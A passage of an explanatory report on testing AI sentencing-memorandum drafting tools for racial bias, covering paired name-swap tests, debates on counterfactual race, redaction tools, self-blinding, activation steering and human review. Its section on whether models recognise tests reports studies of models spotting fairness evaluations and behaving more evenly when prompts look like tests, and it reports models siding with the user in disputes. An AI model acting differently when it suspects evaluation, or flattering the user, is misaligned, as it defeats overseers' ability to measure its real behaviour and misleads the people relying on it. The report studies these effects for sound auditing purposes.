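Adding the overall correction of 3 points to both groups would give 11 per cent for each and no gap. Correcting each group separately gives a gap of 6 points, with an interval from about 1 to 11 points, so the drafts probably differ, but how much is very uncertain. Labelling drafts from the same case files in both groups, as Arawjo recommends for paired designs, should make the estimate more precise.

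Nobody appears to have measured whether graders make different errors on sentencing drafts about Black and White defendants. Törnberg found that models more often labelled text in African American English as angry, so the errors could easily differ if the drafts quote the defendants, even with the names replaced.

The nearest evidence suggests that the choice of lawyers who supply the labels could affect how accurate a grader seems. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), four models matched human raters well enough to pass when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. Two of the others failed only with Latinx raters. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found similar error rates across groups in most of its data, but in one dataset the model disagreed with Black raters 38 per cent of the time and with raters from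 other ethnic groups 23 to 30 per cent of the time.

Lawyers also make mistakes. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose having an expert review a random part of the human sample, including some drafts on which the first readers agreed. In their experiments, combining the expert's decisions with the other labels reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with the expert's decisions alone. But if both the expert and the readers tend to see Black defendants as more dangerous, they may accept an unsupported claim of danger as fair comment, and the corrected rate for Black defendants will be too low. The expert and the readers should therefore work from blinded drafts and case files whenever possible.

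## What these tests cannot show

Even a careful test with accurate scoring can mislead, because changing a defendant's group in a case file may change other things too. A test can also give accurate results for the drafts it compares but miss harm outside them.

### When the label causes the result

In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) studied tests that state a person's group outright. They inserted terms for six racial groups into template sentences, such as a definition of a cartoonist, to produce "a White cartoonist", "an Asian cartoonist" and so on. The three resulting collections had 3,300, 5,555 and 48,840 sentences. Language models then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

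The researchers looked at how often a model wrongly called a positive or neutral sentence negative:

gap = error rate for one group − average error rate across the groups

If the group made no difference, every gap would be about zero. But in the first collection, most models made this error significantly more often for sentences about White people. These models were also less likely to mistake a neutral or negative sentence about White people for a positive one. Similar patterns appeared in the other two collections, and when the researchers prompted models directly instead of training them for the task.

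Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models were prejudiced against White people, although the results suggest it at face value. American writers often mention race when a person is not White and omit it when the person is, a pattern linguists call markedness, so phrases like "a White cartoonist" are rare in the text models learn from. The researchers found a similar pattern for "heterosexual", another label that writers usually omit. Their explanation is still a conjecture, because testing it properly would mean training a model from scratch on text that labels every group equally often. Newer models may be less affected. The widest gap between any two groups averaged 21 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 2 points for Llama 3 8B.

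Police reports routinely state a suspect's race, so "White male" is less odd there than in a definition of a cartoonist. In the experiment on charging memos, leaving out the stated race made no noticeable difference. The label itself is more likely to affect the output if a tester adds "White" to a letter from the defendant's aunt. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest also testing a version with no label, but that version isn't neutral either. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess the race of users who had given no sign of it, and two of the models nearly always guessed White.

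### What else a name can signal

Using names to signal race avoids an odd explicit label, but names also carry other information. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, checked what models inferred from the names in their tests of hiring, lending and medical decisions. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but their impressions of social class also varied with race. A difference in results between two sets of names therefore reflects everything the names suggest, not only race. *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) adds that names can suggest religion, nationality and age. Ethel, for instance, sounds older than Madison.

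A name's rarity is a less obvious possible explanation for differences between drafts. A common first name may be a single token, while a rare one is split into several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) examined nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register and found that single tokens are unequally distributed among them. To study the effects, it compared names of similar frequency and length. A tester can do the same, or add some rare White-sounding names. If those also lead to thinner drafts, rarity is part of the explanation.

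A defendant who loses a paragraph of mitigation because his name suggests he is poor has as good a complaint as one who loses it because his name suggests he is Black. But whether the tool responded to class or race still matters for the legal claim and for anyone trying to fix the tool.

A test that signals race with only one kind of cue can mislead about the direction of a racial gap. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced racial gaps in clearly opposite directions. A test with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32 per cent of the time.

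The cues also differed in how clearly they conveyed race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99 per cent of cases when the prompt stated their race, but in only 9 to 36 per cent when it gave a name. Yet a model can treat a group differently without identifying it. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers. So testers still have to check whether a cue changes the draft, even if the drafting tool can't identify which group the cue suggests.

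These users were asking for advice about themselves, and the models could reply only with "yes", "no" or a number. A defendant's name in a long case file may have a different effect.

### Can models recognise a test?

There is direct evidence that models can recognise a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rank sets of four applications, then showed each model the request it had been given, in a separate session, and asked what it was for. The models described the request as a fairness or bias test about 89 per cent of the time when the four applications were identical apart from the names, but only 2 per cent of the time when the applications also differed in quality.

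The models ranked all four applicants equally in every identical set and in none of the varied sets. These ties do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference, because the models also gave equal ranks when otherwise identical applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Equal ranks are correct for such applications, whether or not a model detects that it is being tested.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found a larger contrast when 14 models divided $10,000 between people asking for help. When the appeals differed only in the names, the typical model split the money equally every time, and the average racial gap was $36. When the appeals told different stories, the gap rose to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised a test, or may have learned during training to respond fairly to prompts that look like one. A third possibility is that the appeals with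 only the names changed gave no reason to favour anyone. Part of the increase may also be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and varied stories can produce larger gaps by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gap in their disguised sets.

Two other experiments changed the apparent purpose of the prompt. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced bias in a donation task, though this bias came from the models' own values and did not concern social groups. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested six open models and found that prompts resembling a gender-bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

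It's hard to say how often a particular model recognises tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered multiple-choice answers instead of an open question, the models chose "fairness test" for 70 per cent of the disguised sets and for 74 per cent of similar sets with no racial contrast. The list of answers apparently suggested the idea. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of ordinary conversations for comparison can change which models seem best at spotting evaluations.

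Each request in a paired test of a drafting tool contains only one defendant, so the model never sees the comparison that revealed the purpose of the ranking and donation experiments. A three-line case file with a conspicuous name might still look artificial. In hiring tests described in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), models showed little bias with simple prompts, but adding realistic details about the employer produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 per cent in favour of Black candidates. This is another reason to use real closed files. The office could also ask the model, in a new session, an open question about the purpose of a few requests, although the answer would not prove what had influenced the draft.

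### Can a tester change only a defendant's race?

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) rejects the usual idea behind paired tests, which is that discrimination is the effect of changing a person's race while everything else stays the same. Better names and more realistic files would not resolve this objection.

The argument starts from the view that race is a social category, not a biological one. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and housing policy created the racial categories that Americans now take for granted. If so, a tester cannot separate race from the rest of a person, because it affects what the person's other characteristics mean. For example, the police had stopped and searched the young man eleven times without finding anything. If he is Black and lives in a city that stops Black teenagers far more often, those stops are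 part of a documented pattern, but if he is White, the same eleven stops might be a run of bad luck.

Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, meaning that the word, like "cruel", both describes an act and judges it. A measured difference alone can't show whether an act was discriminatory. Deciding that also requires an account of the social practices that make up the category, and a moral theory of how people should treat one another given those practices.

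Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, show where such judgements enter an ordinary study. For a prosecutor deciding whether to file charges, researchers usually define the effect of race as:

effect = average of [decision if the prosecutor sees a Black suspect, given facts X − decision if the prosecutor sees a White suspect, given facts X]

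The researcher has to decide which facts to keep the same in both files. Suppose a prosecutor who reads a Black-sounding name also assumes that the suspect is poor. Stating the same income in both files removes that assumption, and may also remove part of the effect of seeing a Black suspect. If the files don't mention income, the assumption remains. Either design can be reasonable, but the choice depends on whether the researcher thinks acting on the assumption would be discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't oppose testing, but they want researchers to state and defend such choices.

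In defense of causal tests, Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that an experiment changes the decision-maker's perception of race, not race itself. This fits an employer reading a CV, but Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that it requires the researcher to specify who perceived what and when. A researcher can find discrimination by a hiring committee without knowing how many people read the CV. Weinberger instead describes the tester as changing a signal, such as a name. Changing the name tests for racial discrimination if the name reliably conveys race in that setting and any difference in outcome isn't due to something else it conveys. This account suits a drafting tool because it doesn't depend on whether a language model perceives anything.

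Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of components, including some that an experimenter can change. A tester might vary the defendant's name, dialect and neighbourhood in turn. Tonneau and colleagues' results support this approach, since different cues had different effects. But a component can matter for reasons unrelated to race, as the neighbourhood does when the defendant lives next door to the shop he robbed, so the tester still has to explain why a particular effect counts as racial.

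Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, offer a more formal answer. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red. These explanations don't compete, because red is a more general description of crimson, scarlet and other shades. Colour still causes the pecking, even though nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade.

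Mossé and colleagues treat race as a general description of many social and physical details, so changing race always means changing some of those details. The researcher specifies which details make up race in a mapping called an alignment. The general description works if changing the details and then translating the result through the alignment gives the same answer as changing race directly. Two researchers who disagree about whether income belongs in the alignment may reach different verdicts from the same data, but readers can see why. Mossé and colleagues accept that the alignment needs a moral and factual defence, so their reply saves the causal test but still requires the defence that Kohler-Hausmann demands.

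A paired test would still be useful if the objection succeeded. If a tester replaces one name with another in a case file and the drafts differ by more than chance would explain, the new name caused the difference in that tool, with that prompt and those files. To call this racial prejudice, the tester must also argue that the name mattered because of the race it signals, and that the law gives no reason for the difference. A lawyer can object without a theory of race if a tool omits a client's documented illness because the name in the file changed.

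A test that finds no difference may show that the client's name doesn't affect the drafts, but it doesn't show that the tool treats Black clients justly. Drafts that are equally shallow for everyone can leave out context that matters more to Black clients.

### Identical treatment and unequal burdens

A paired test begins with a finished case file, so it can't show how each group came to be in court. Suppose the tool has a prosecution default that adds two months to every sentence, and courts sentence 300 of every 100,000 people in one group and 100 in another. The default then adds 600 months per 100,000 people in the first group and 200 in the second. A paired test would miss this gap because the default adds the same two months to every sentence.

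| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People sentenced per 100,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Months added to each sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Total months added per 100,000 people | 600 | 200 |

The paired test correctly finds no gap, because the tool adds two months to both versions of every file. But Group A serves an extra 50 years in prison per 100,000 people, while Group B serves less than 17 extra years. If Group A commits more crime, that would explain why it has more defendants, but it would not justify two extra months for any of them.

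The burden can also be unequal among people who are already in court. Suppose the tool adds two months only for defendants held in custody before sentencing. In Meixner's sample, 55% of White defendants and 77% of Black defendants were in custody, so the average addition would be 1.10 months for White defendants and 1.54 months for Black defendants. A test that changes only race would miss this too, because both versions of a file have the same custody status. To find it, the office would have to test the effect of custody separately, then apply the result to its actual clients.

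### When a test finds no significant difference

A finding of "no significant difference" does not prove equality, especially in a small test. If the office had used 20 case files instead of 40, an average gap of 40 words would have had a 95 per cent interval from about −30 to 110. That interval includes both zero and gaps larger than the office's equivalence margin.

Vohra and Ravikiran had the same problem in a real study. They found no significant racial gap in hiring, lending or medical triage, and wanted to rule out a penalty as large as 0.067 places in the ranking, the largest that Lukk had reported. After collecting more data on hiring, they could exclude any penalty above 0.052 places. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either field.

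Averages can also hide differences that cancel out. A tool might write 80 more words of mitigation for White defendants in drug cases and 80 fewer in fraud cases. If the files are split evenly between the two, the average gap is zero even though the tool treats defendants unequally in both.

The same can happen when traits combine. Suppose a tool writes these amounts of mitigation:

| | Men | Women | Average |
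|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 1,000 words | 900 words | 950 words |
| Black defendants | 900 words | 1,000 words | 950 words |
| Average | 950 words | 950 words | |

Separate tests of race and gender would both find nothing, yet Black men get 100 fewer words than White men.

Testing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Five traits with three values each, such as three age groups or three levels of education, make 243 combinations. With 40 case files and 10 drafts per version, the office would need 97,200 drafts. Comparing each combination with every other would take 29,403 comparisons, and about 1,470 of them would look significant at the 5 per cent level even if the tool treated everyone alike. An office can realistically test only a few combinations, perhaps those most common among its clients, and will not know how the tool treats the rest.

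### New models, prompts, languages and courts

A test result can also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose White-sounding names for an interview call 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, showed no clear preference. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. The study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation as a whole, but it shows that a vendor's next model can reverse a result.

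The task matters as well. The same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the charging memos and showed no clear racial gap there, so an office that used either study to predict the other's result would have been wrong.

Evidence is mixed on whether rewording a prompt changes the bias a test measures. When Gao and Kreiss made small changes to prompts from earlier studies of gender bias, the measured bias often shifted or reversed. This did not happen in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test. A tester therefore can't know in advance whether rewording a particular drafting prompt will change the result.

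Some biases persist across languages. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found largely similar patterns of bias in Dutch and English when models made decisions about people, but very little bias in either language when the models wrote summaries. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged non-Western countries and companies from the Global South more negatively whatever the language, though that study did not test individual people. Neither result covers sentencing arguments.

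A test's results in one jurisdiction may not hold in another. A name that signals race in the US state of Georgia may only sound foreign in Greece, and a defence argument that is optional in Texas may be essential for an Indigenous client in Ontario. An Ontario office that wants to rely on an American test would need to repeat it with Canadian case files, names that Canadians associate with the relevant groups, and readers who know Canadian sentencing law.

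## Ways to reduce the bias a test finds

If the public defender's office finds that its drafting tool writes less mitigation for Black defendants, it could remove identity cues from the case file, change the instructions or example documents, alter the model, compare several drafts, or rely on lawyers to correct the result. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on complete sentencing memoranda. The evidence comes from other tasks, such as police reports, hiring and sentence recommendations, so the office would have to retest its own tool after each change.

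The retest should use new case files, because a remedy adjusted to the old ones may work only on them. It should also measure the quality of the drafts, because a tool could close a 60-word gap in mitigation by cutting 60 words from every White defendant's memorandum, which would not help any defendant.

### Removing race from police reports

California already uses blinding on a large scale, though for charging decisions, not sentencing. A law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police narrative that omits names, stated race and skin colour. Walia and colleagues developed an open-source tool called bc2 to make these redactions. Twenty-nine of the state's 58 counties reported using it, and prosecutors reviewed at least 119,030 cases with it in 2025.

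bc2 first converts the police report, which may be a poor scan, into plain text. GPT-4.1 then finds the narrative and replaces the identity cues with placeholders. Each person keeps the same placeholder throughout, so a prosecutor can follow who did what. If the model has changed too much of the other wording, bc2 rejects the output and tries again. bc2 also removes addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses, and hair and eye colour, although the law does not require it to.

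Walia and colleagues collected 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states for a validation published in September 2026. They measured missed redactions on 1,067 of the reports, excluding short narratives and reports that agencies had already censored. They used GPT-5.5 to look for remaining cues and corrected its results with human labels. They found that 3.3 per cent of narratives still contained at least one piece of information that the law targets.

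When the researchers also counted places, the figure was 6.7 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the first version of bc2, which often missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. They used the same reports to improve the tool and to measure its errors, so it may do somewhat worse on new reports.

Even a perfect redaction leaves clues to a person's race. To measure how much they reveal, the researchers took 1,445 reports that stated the arrested person's race, had a language model score each possible clue, and used the scores to predict whether the person was White. They then repeated the prediction without the clues that each kind of redaction should remove. The table gives the probability that the prediction would correctly identify which of two people from the same county was White, when only one was. Guessing would score 0.5.

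| Clues available | Probability of a correct ranking | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the narrative | 0.821 | 0.722 to 0.866 |
| What remains after the redactions the law requires | 0.702 | 0.659 to 0.726 |
| What remains after bc2's wider redactions | 0.627 | 0.579 to 0.664 |
| Only basics, such as the county's population and the alleged offence | 0.529 | 0.501 to 0.587 |

A prosecutor always knows the basics, so 0.529 is the realistic floor. The wider redactions removed about 43 per cent of the racial signal that the legal minimum left above that floor:

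(0.702 − 0.627) ÷ (0.702 − 0.529) ≈ 43 per cent

These figures hold only if the tool catches every cue it targets. An experienced local prosecutor might also guess better or worse than a statistical model. The figures don't measure whether blinding makes charging decisions fairer. Walia and colleagues have finished a randomised trial on that question but did not report its results with the validation. They warn that prosecutors in some places might assume every unnamed suspect belongs to a disadvantaged group and treat them all more harshly.

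### Why a sentencing argument is harder to blind

A charging decision depends mainly on what happened during the alleged crime, but a sentencing memorandum also has to explain a person's life, and many of the details that make it persuasive can reveal race. The young man the police had stopped eleven times has a better argument if his lawyer can connect those stops to the city's report on Black teenagers. If the office removes his race from the file, the tool can't make that connection. In Canada, a blinded draft for an Indigenous client could leave out background that the judge has a duty to consider.

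Removing only the obvious labels keeps more of the life history but may not work. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a Manhattan Institute report, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion or a mortgage. The models chose the woman 56.4 per cent of the time when the documents stated each person's gender, and 54.1 per cent when Rozado removed that statement but kept the names. A much smaller difference by ethnicity disappeared when he removed the ethnicity label, even though the names stayed.

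Removing names may not be enough either. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. The models made different hiring decisions when the CV listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, than when it listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. A sentencing file contains many similar details, including schools, churches and the defendant's own words. bc2 deliberately leaves quoted speech unchanged because prosecutors need the original wording, so it would not prevent bias based on dialect.

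A practical compromise is to draft in two stages. The tool writes the sections on the offence, health, work and family from a redacted file, in which placeholders such as "the defendant's sister" replace names. A lawyer then restores the names and adds any argument that depends on the client's identity. This takes the lawyer time, and the added arguments may vary in quality between lawyers. It could still prevent a name from determining whether the draft mentions a documented illness.

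A name-swap test reveals little about the first stage because, if the redaction works, the two versions of a file become identical and any difference between the drafts is chance. The office should confirm that the redacted versions match, then test the effect of any remaining cues, such as dialect. It should also check that the redaction has not removed useful mitigation. For example, deleting the name of a specialist clinic might remove the only evidence that the client received specialist treatment.

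### Telling a model to ignore race

Telling a model to ignore race takes almost no effort, but it works less well than removing the information. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote each decision for every combination of four races and two genders, which made 520 prompts, and added a version of each that mentioned neither race nor gender.

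For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no":

preference = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

The table shows how far, on average, this preference was from the same model's answer to the version without race or gender. A distance of zero would mean that including them did not change the model's answer.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
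|---|---|---|
| No instruction about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore race and gender" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "Answer as if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| The answer of a separate copy that saw only the redacted version | Below 1.34 | Below 3.85 |

The instructions reduced some differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people. But they also moved the answers further from the blinded ones, which can happen because an instruction changes the answers for everyone. When told to ignore race and gender, for example, both models became more likely to say yes overall. A similar instruction in a drafting tool might narrow a racial gap but make every memorandum blander, which is another reason to check quality as well as the gap.

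The last row of the table describes the method that Christian and Mazor call self-blinding. The model sends a redacted question to a new copy of itself, which has no access to the original conversation, and then reads the copy's answer. Both models usually accepted that answer, and the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

When left to do this unaided, the models consulted a copy in at most 35 per cent of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender or to answer as if they didn't know them. GPT-4.1's requests to the copy never stated the person's race or gender, but 18 to 33 per cent of them still contained gendered pronouns. An office should therefore have separate software do the redaction, and send the redacted file to a new session every time. This adds a second request and some delay. Nobody has tested whether the benefit carries over from one-word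 answers to eight-page arguments.

Adding general legal principles to some prompts reduced the sentencing gap in *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* but did not eliminate it. Karvonen and Marks put one of four warnings against bias in every hiring prompt, but when the prompts were realistic, interview rates still differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions, so reading their explanations would not have exposed the bias.

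A drafting prompt may help more if it asks for something a lawyer can check instead of saying "be fair". For example, it could require a paragraph on every documented illness, with the page number of the record. No direct evidence supports this, but the office could easily test it by counting how many documented illnesses appear in the drafts for each group.

### Changing the examples

If a search tool retrieves less detailed memoranda for Black clients, the office could run the search on a redacted description of the case, or use the same few examples for everyone. Lawyers could choose examples with well-developed sections on health, family and work. Shared examples would fit individual cases less well, since a memorandum written for a bank robber may be a bad guide for a tax fraud case. The office could keep separate examples for different offences, as long as the client's identity doesn't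 affect which ones it uses.

There is no direct evidence that this reduces group bias in sentencing drafts. The office can retest it by repeating the name swap on the search itself and then comparing the drafts as before. If the search returns the same documents for each name but the gap remains, the search was not the only cause.

### Changing the model

Further training is more expensive and equally untested for sentencing. Developers could take paired case files, have lawyers write or select a strong memorandum for each file, and train the model to argue equally well for both defendants in each pair. They would need many expert examples and permission to use confidential files, and might have to repeat the work for each new model.

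Training may also reduce bias only for the cue it targets. This seems to have happened with GPT-3.5, where training on human ratings reduced open racism but not prejudice about dialect. A retest should therefore include names, dialects and offences that were not in the training examples.

Another approach changes the model's internal calculations without training it again. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, **u**, that roughly corresponds to race. They then adjusted each activation **v** to a neutral midpoint, *b*, along that direction:

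**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

The term in brackets measures how far the activation leans towards one group, and the subtraction removes that lean. The researchers did the same for gender. The remaining gaps in the hiring tests were usually under 1 per cent and always under 2.5 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5 per cent for two of the models and by up to 3.7 per cent for others.

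The method needs access to the model's internals, so an office that rents a commercial tool can't apply it. It may also not transfer from one task to another. Karvonen and Marks found the direction using simple invented scenarios, and it still worked on real CVs. But *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reports less consistent results. In Gemma, a correction developed on university admissions cut a bias score for hiring from 7.28 to 2.67, but similar transfers did not meaningfully reduce bias in Llama 3.2.

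Even if the method reduces bias in hiring, it may not do so in sentencing. It might also make the model worse at discussing race when a client's case calls for that, so the retest should include a case file with evidence of racial profiling.

### Comparing several drafts

A defence lawyer could ask the tool to draft the prosecution's argument as well as her own. The prosecution draft might include an argument against a favourable fact that the defence draft left out, and it would show her what to prepare for. This could help with a tool that defaults to the prosecution's view, but it is a weak remedy for bias against a group, because both drafts might omit the same favourable fact, such as an illness. No published study appears to have tested this method on sentencing arguments.

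A lawyer shouldn't rely on the AI tool to judge which side is stronger. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 everyday disputes, such as a disagreement between roommates about cleaning, and gave two models both accounts of each. They changed only the order of the accounts and which one the user called "my side". Both models tended to support the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to favour the user made it favour the other party instead. The lawyer can hide which side she is on by starting a new session and using neutral labels, such as "Person D" and "Person Q".

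Several defence drafts of the same case may be more useful. Suppose the tool mentions a documented illness in 70 per cent of drafts for White defendants and 50 per cent for Black defendants. A lawyer generates four drafts for each client and keeps every mitigating fact that the file supports. If the drafts vary independently, the chance that all four omit the illness is:

- White defendants: 0.3⁴ ≈ 1 per cent
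- Black defendants: 0.5⁴ ≈ 6 per cent

Combining four drafts reduces the gap from 20 percentage points to about 5, but the lawyer has four times as much to read and more invented facts to catch. If 5 per cent of drafts contain an invented drug habit, about 19 per cent of sets of four will contain at least one. The method also can't recover a fact that the tool never mentions for one group. To retest it, the office should compare the combined memoranda, because the single drafts will still show the original gap.

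### Is human review enough?

All these remedies leave a lawyer responsible for the final text, but the lawyer may not notice bias in it. One reason is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The report finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

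Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how racially biased AI recommendations affect people's hiring decisions. They had 528 people read CVs for 16 occupations and choose three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes for each choice. Without AI, or with recommendations that treated the groups equally, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them. The researchers had simulated the recommendations, and the most extreme ones always preferred the same group. That bias would be easier to notice than a slightly less thorough sentencing memorandum.

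Human review sometimes helps. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, an AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer. Recruiters' choices from those recommendations scored 0.791. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, supports giving reviewers information about a recommendation's fairness, although it also used simulated recommendations.

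In the most relevant legal experiment, 66 law students checked whether creditors had met the requirements for winning a debt collection case in which the debtor never responded (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*). Half the reviews used an AI assistant that linked each recommendation to a passage in the file. These reviews were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across the requirements, and took about a quarter less time. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted one on a question that students without the assistant had answered correctly.

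Links from the draft to the case file would help a lawyer catch an invented drug habit, because no page would support it. They wouldn't reveal that the draft left out a diagnosis, because they only cover what the draft includes. To catch omissions, the lawyer needs a list of the mitigating facts in the file before reading the draft. If the same tool makes the list, it may leave out the same facts.

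Worledge and colleagues also swapped the debtors' names across racial and gender groups in 155 cases. The assistant's accuracy was equivalent, within a margin of 2 percentage points, for every pair of groups they compared. This name swap is a good model for a retest, but it tested only the assistant and did not show whether the students corrected its mistakes equally often for every group.

Virginia's experience suggests why that matters. According to *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), the state introduced a tool in July 2002 to help judges identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. *Assessing Risk* explains that the tool was actuarial, meaning it calculated a risk score from statistics. It was not a language model and did not write arguments.

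Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions, led by Yi-Jen Ho. The AI tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 per cent more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. They also narrowed the gap between men and women. But when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges declined it more often for Black offenders. Black offenders received alternatives 6 per cent less often than similar White offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer.

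These are court records, not an experiment, so judges may have responded to differences the records did not capture. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, also found that Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, but unlike Ho, they found no detectable reduction in overall incarceration. Both results could hold if judges jailed fewer low-risk offenders but became stricter with others.

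The participants in the hiring experiment followed biased advice too closely, while Virginia's judges seem to have rejected lenient advice unevenly. A lawyer using a drafting tool could make either mistake, by accepting a thin memorandum for a Black client or by cutting a good paragraph about his childhood because it sounds like an excuse.

To test the review itself, the office could delete the same documented illness from drafts for White and Black versions of a case file. Each lawyer would receive only one version of a file, along with the full record. The office would then count how often the lawyers put the illness back for each group. It should also include some complete drafts and check whether the lawyers cut more mitigation for one group than for the other.

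## Who should test legal AI, when, and to what standard

The public defender's office can run a paired test on its drafting tool, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. The companies that can do those things don't have the office's case files. Thorough testing therefore requires several organisations, and each has some reason to overlook a problem or play it down.

### What each organisation can see and change

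| Organisation | What it can see | What it can change | Why it might hide or overlook bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, human ratings, internal tests | The model | Bad results hurt sales, and sentencing is a tiny part of its market |
| Product vendor | Its built-in instructions, search system and perhaps customers' usage | Those instructions, the search system, the choice of model | It sells the tool as a safe way to save time |
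| Law office or prosecutor | Case files, prompts, drafts, lawyers' edits | Prompts, examples, human review, whether to use the tool | It has paid for the tool and needs the time; a prosecutor may also fear challenges to past sentences |
| Court | Papers filed by both sides, and the sentences | Filing rules, its own staff's tools | A finding of bias could reopen finished cases |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the others hand over | Nothing directly | The company under audit may be paying the fee |

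Buyers often know little about what they are buying. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) notes that vendors of police-report software keep their algorithms closed even to the agencies that use them. The Federation of American Scientists adds that these companies rarely disclose the sources of their training data. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, by Pulvino and colleagues, argues that many specialised legal products are general models with minor changes, and that regulators should make vendors document how much they have customised them. This documentation would help testers, because a bias in one lightly customised product is a reason to check every other product built on the same model.

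An office's strongest power is to refuse a tool. According to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police in 2024 that they would not accept AI-drafted narratives for the time being. Axon's Draft One had wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene. A judge is less able to notice bias, because judges see only the memorandum a lawyer files.

Given the table, a sensible division is for developers to test for general tendencies, such as prejudice about dialect, for vendors to test the finished product on sentencing memoranda for the prosecution and the defense, and for the office to test it on local cases. An auditor should then repeat part of the vendor's test with files the vendor has never seen, and courts should decide what records lawyers must keep.

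### A testing programme for an office

Testing should start before the office signs a contract. The office can ask the vendor which model the product uses, what paired tests the vendor has run, and whether the office may publish its own test results. The contract should also require the vendor to tell the office about any change of model, and to let the office keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

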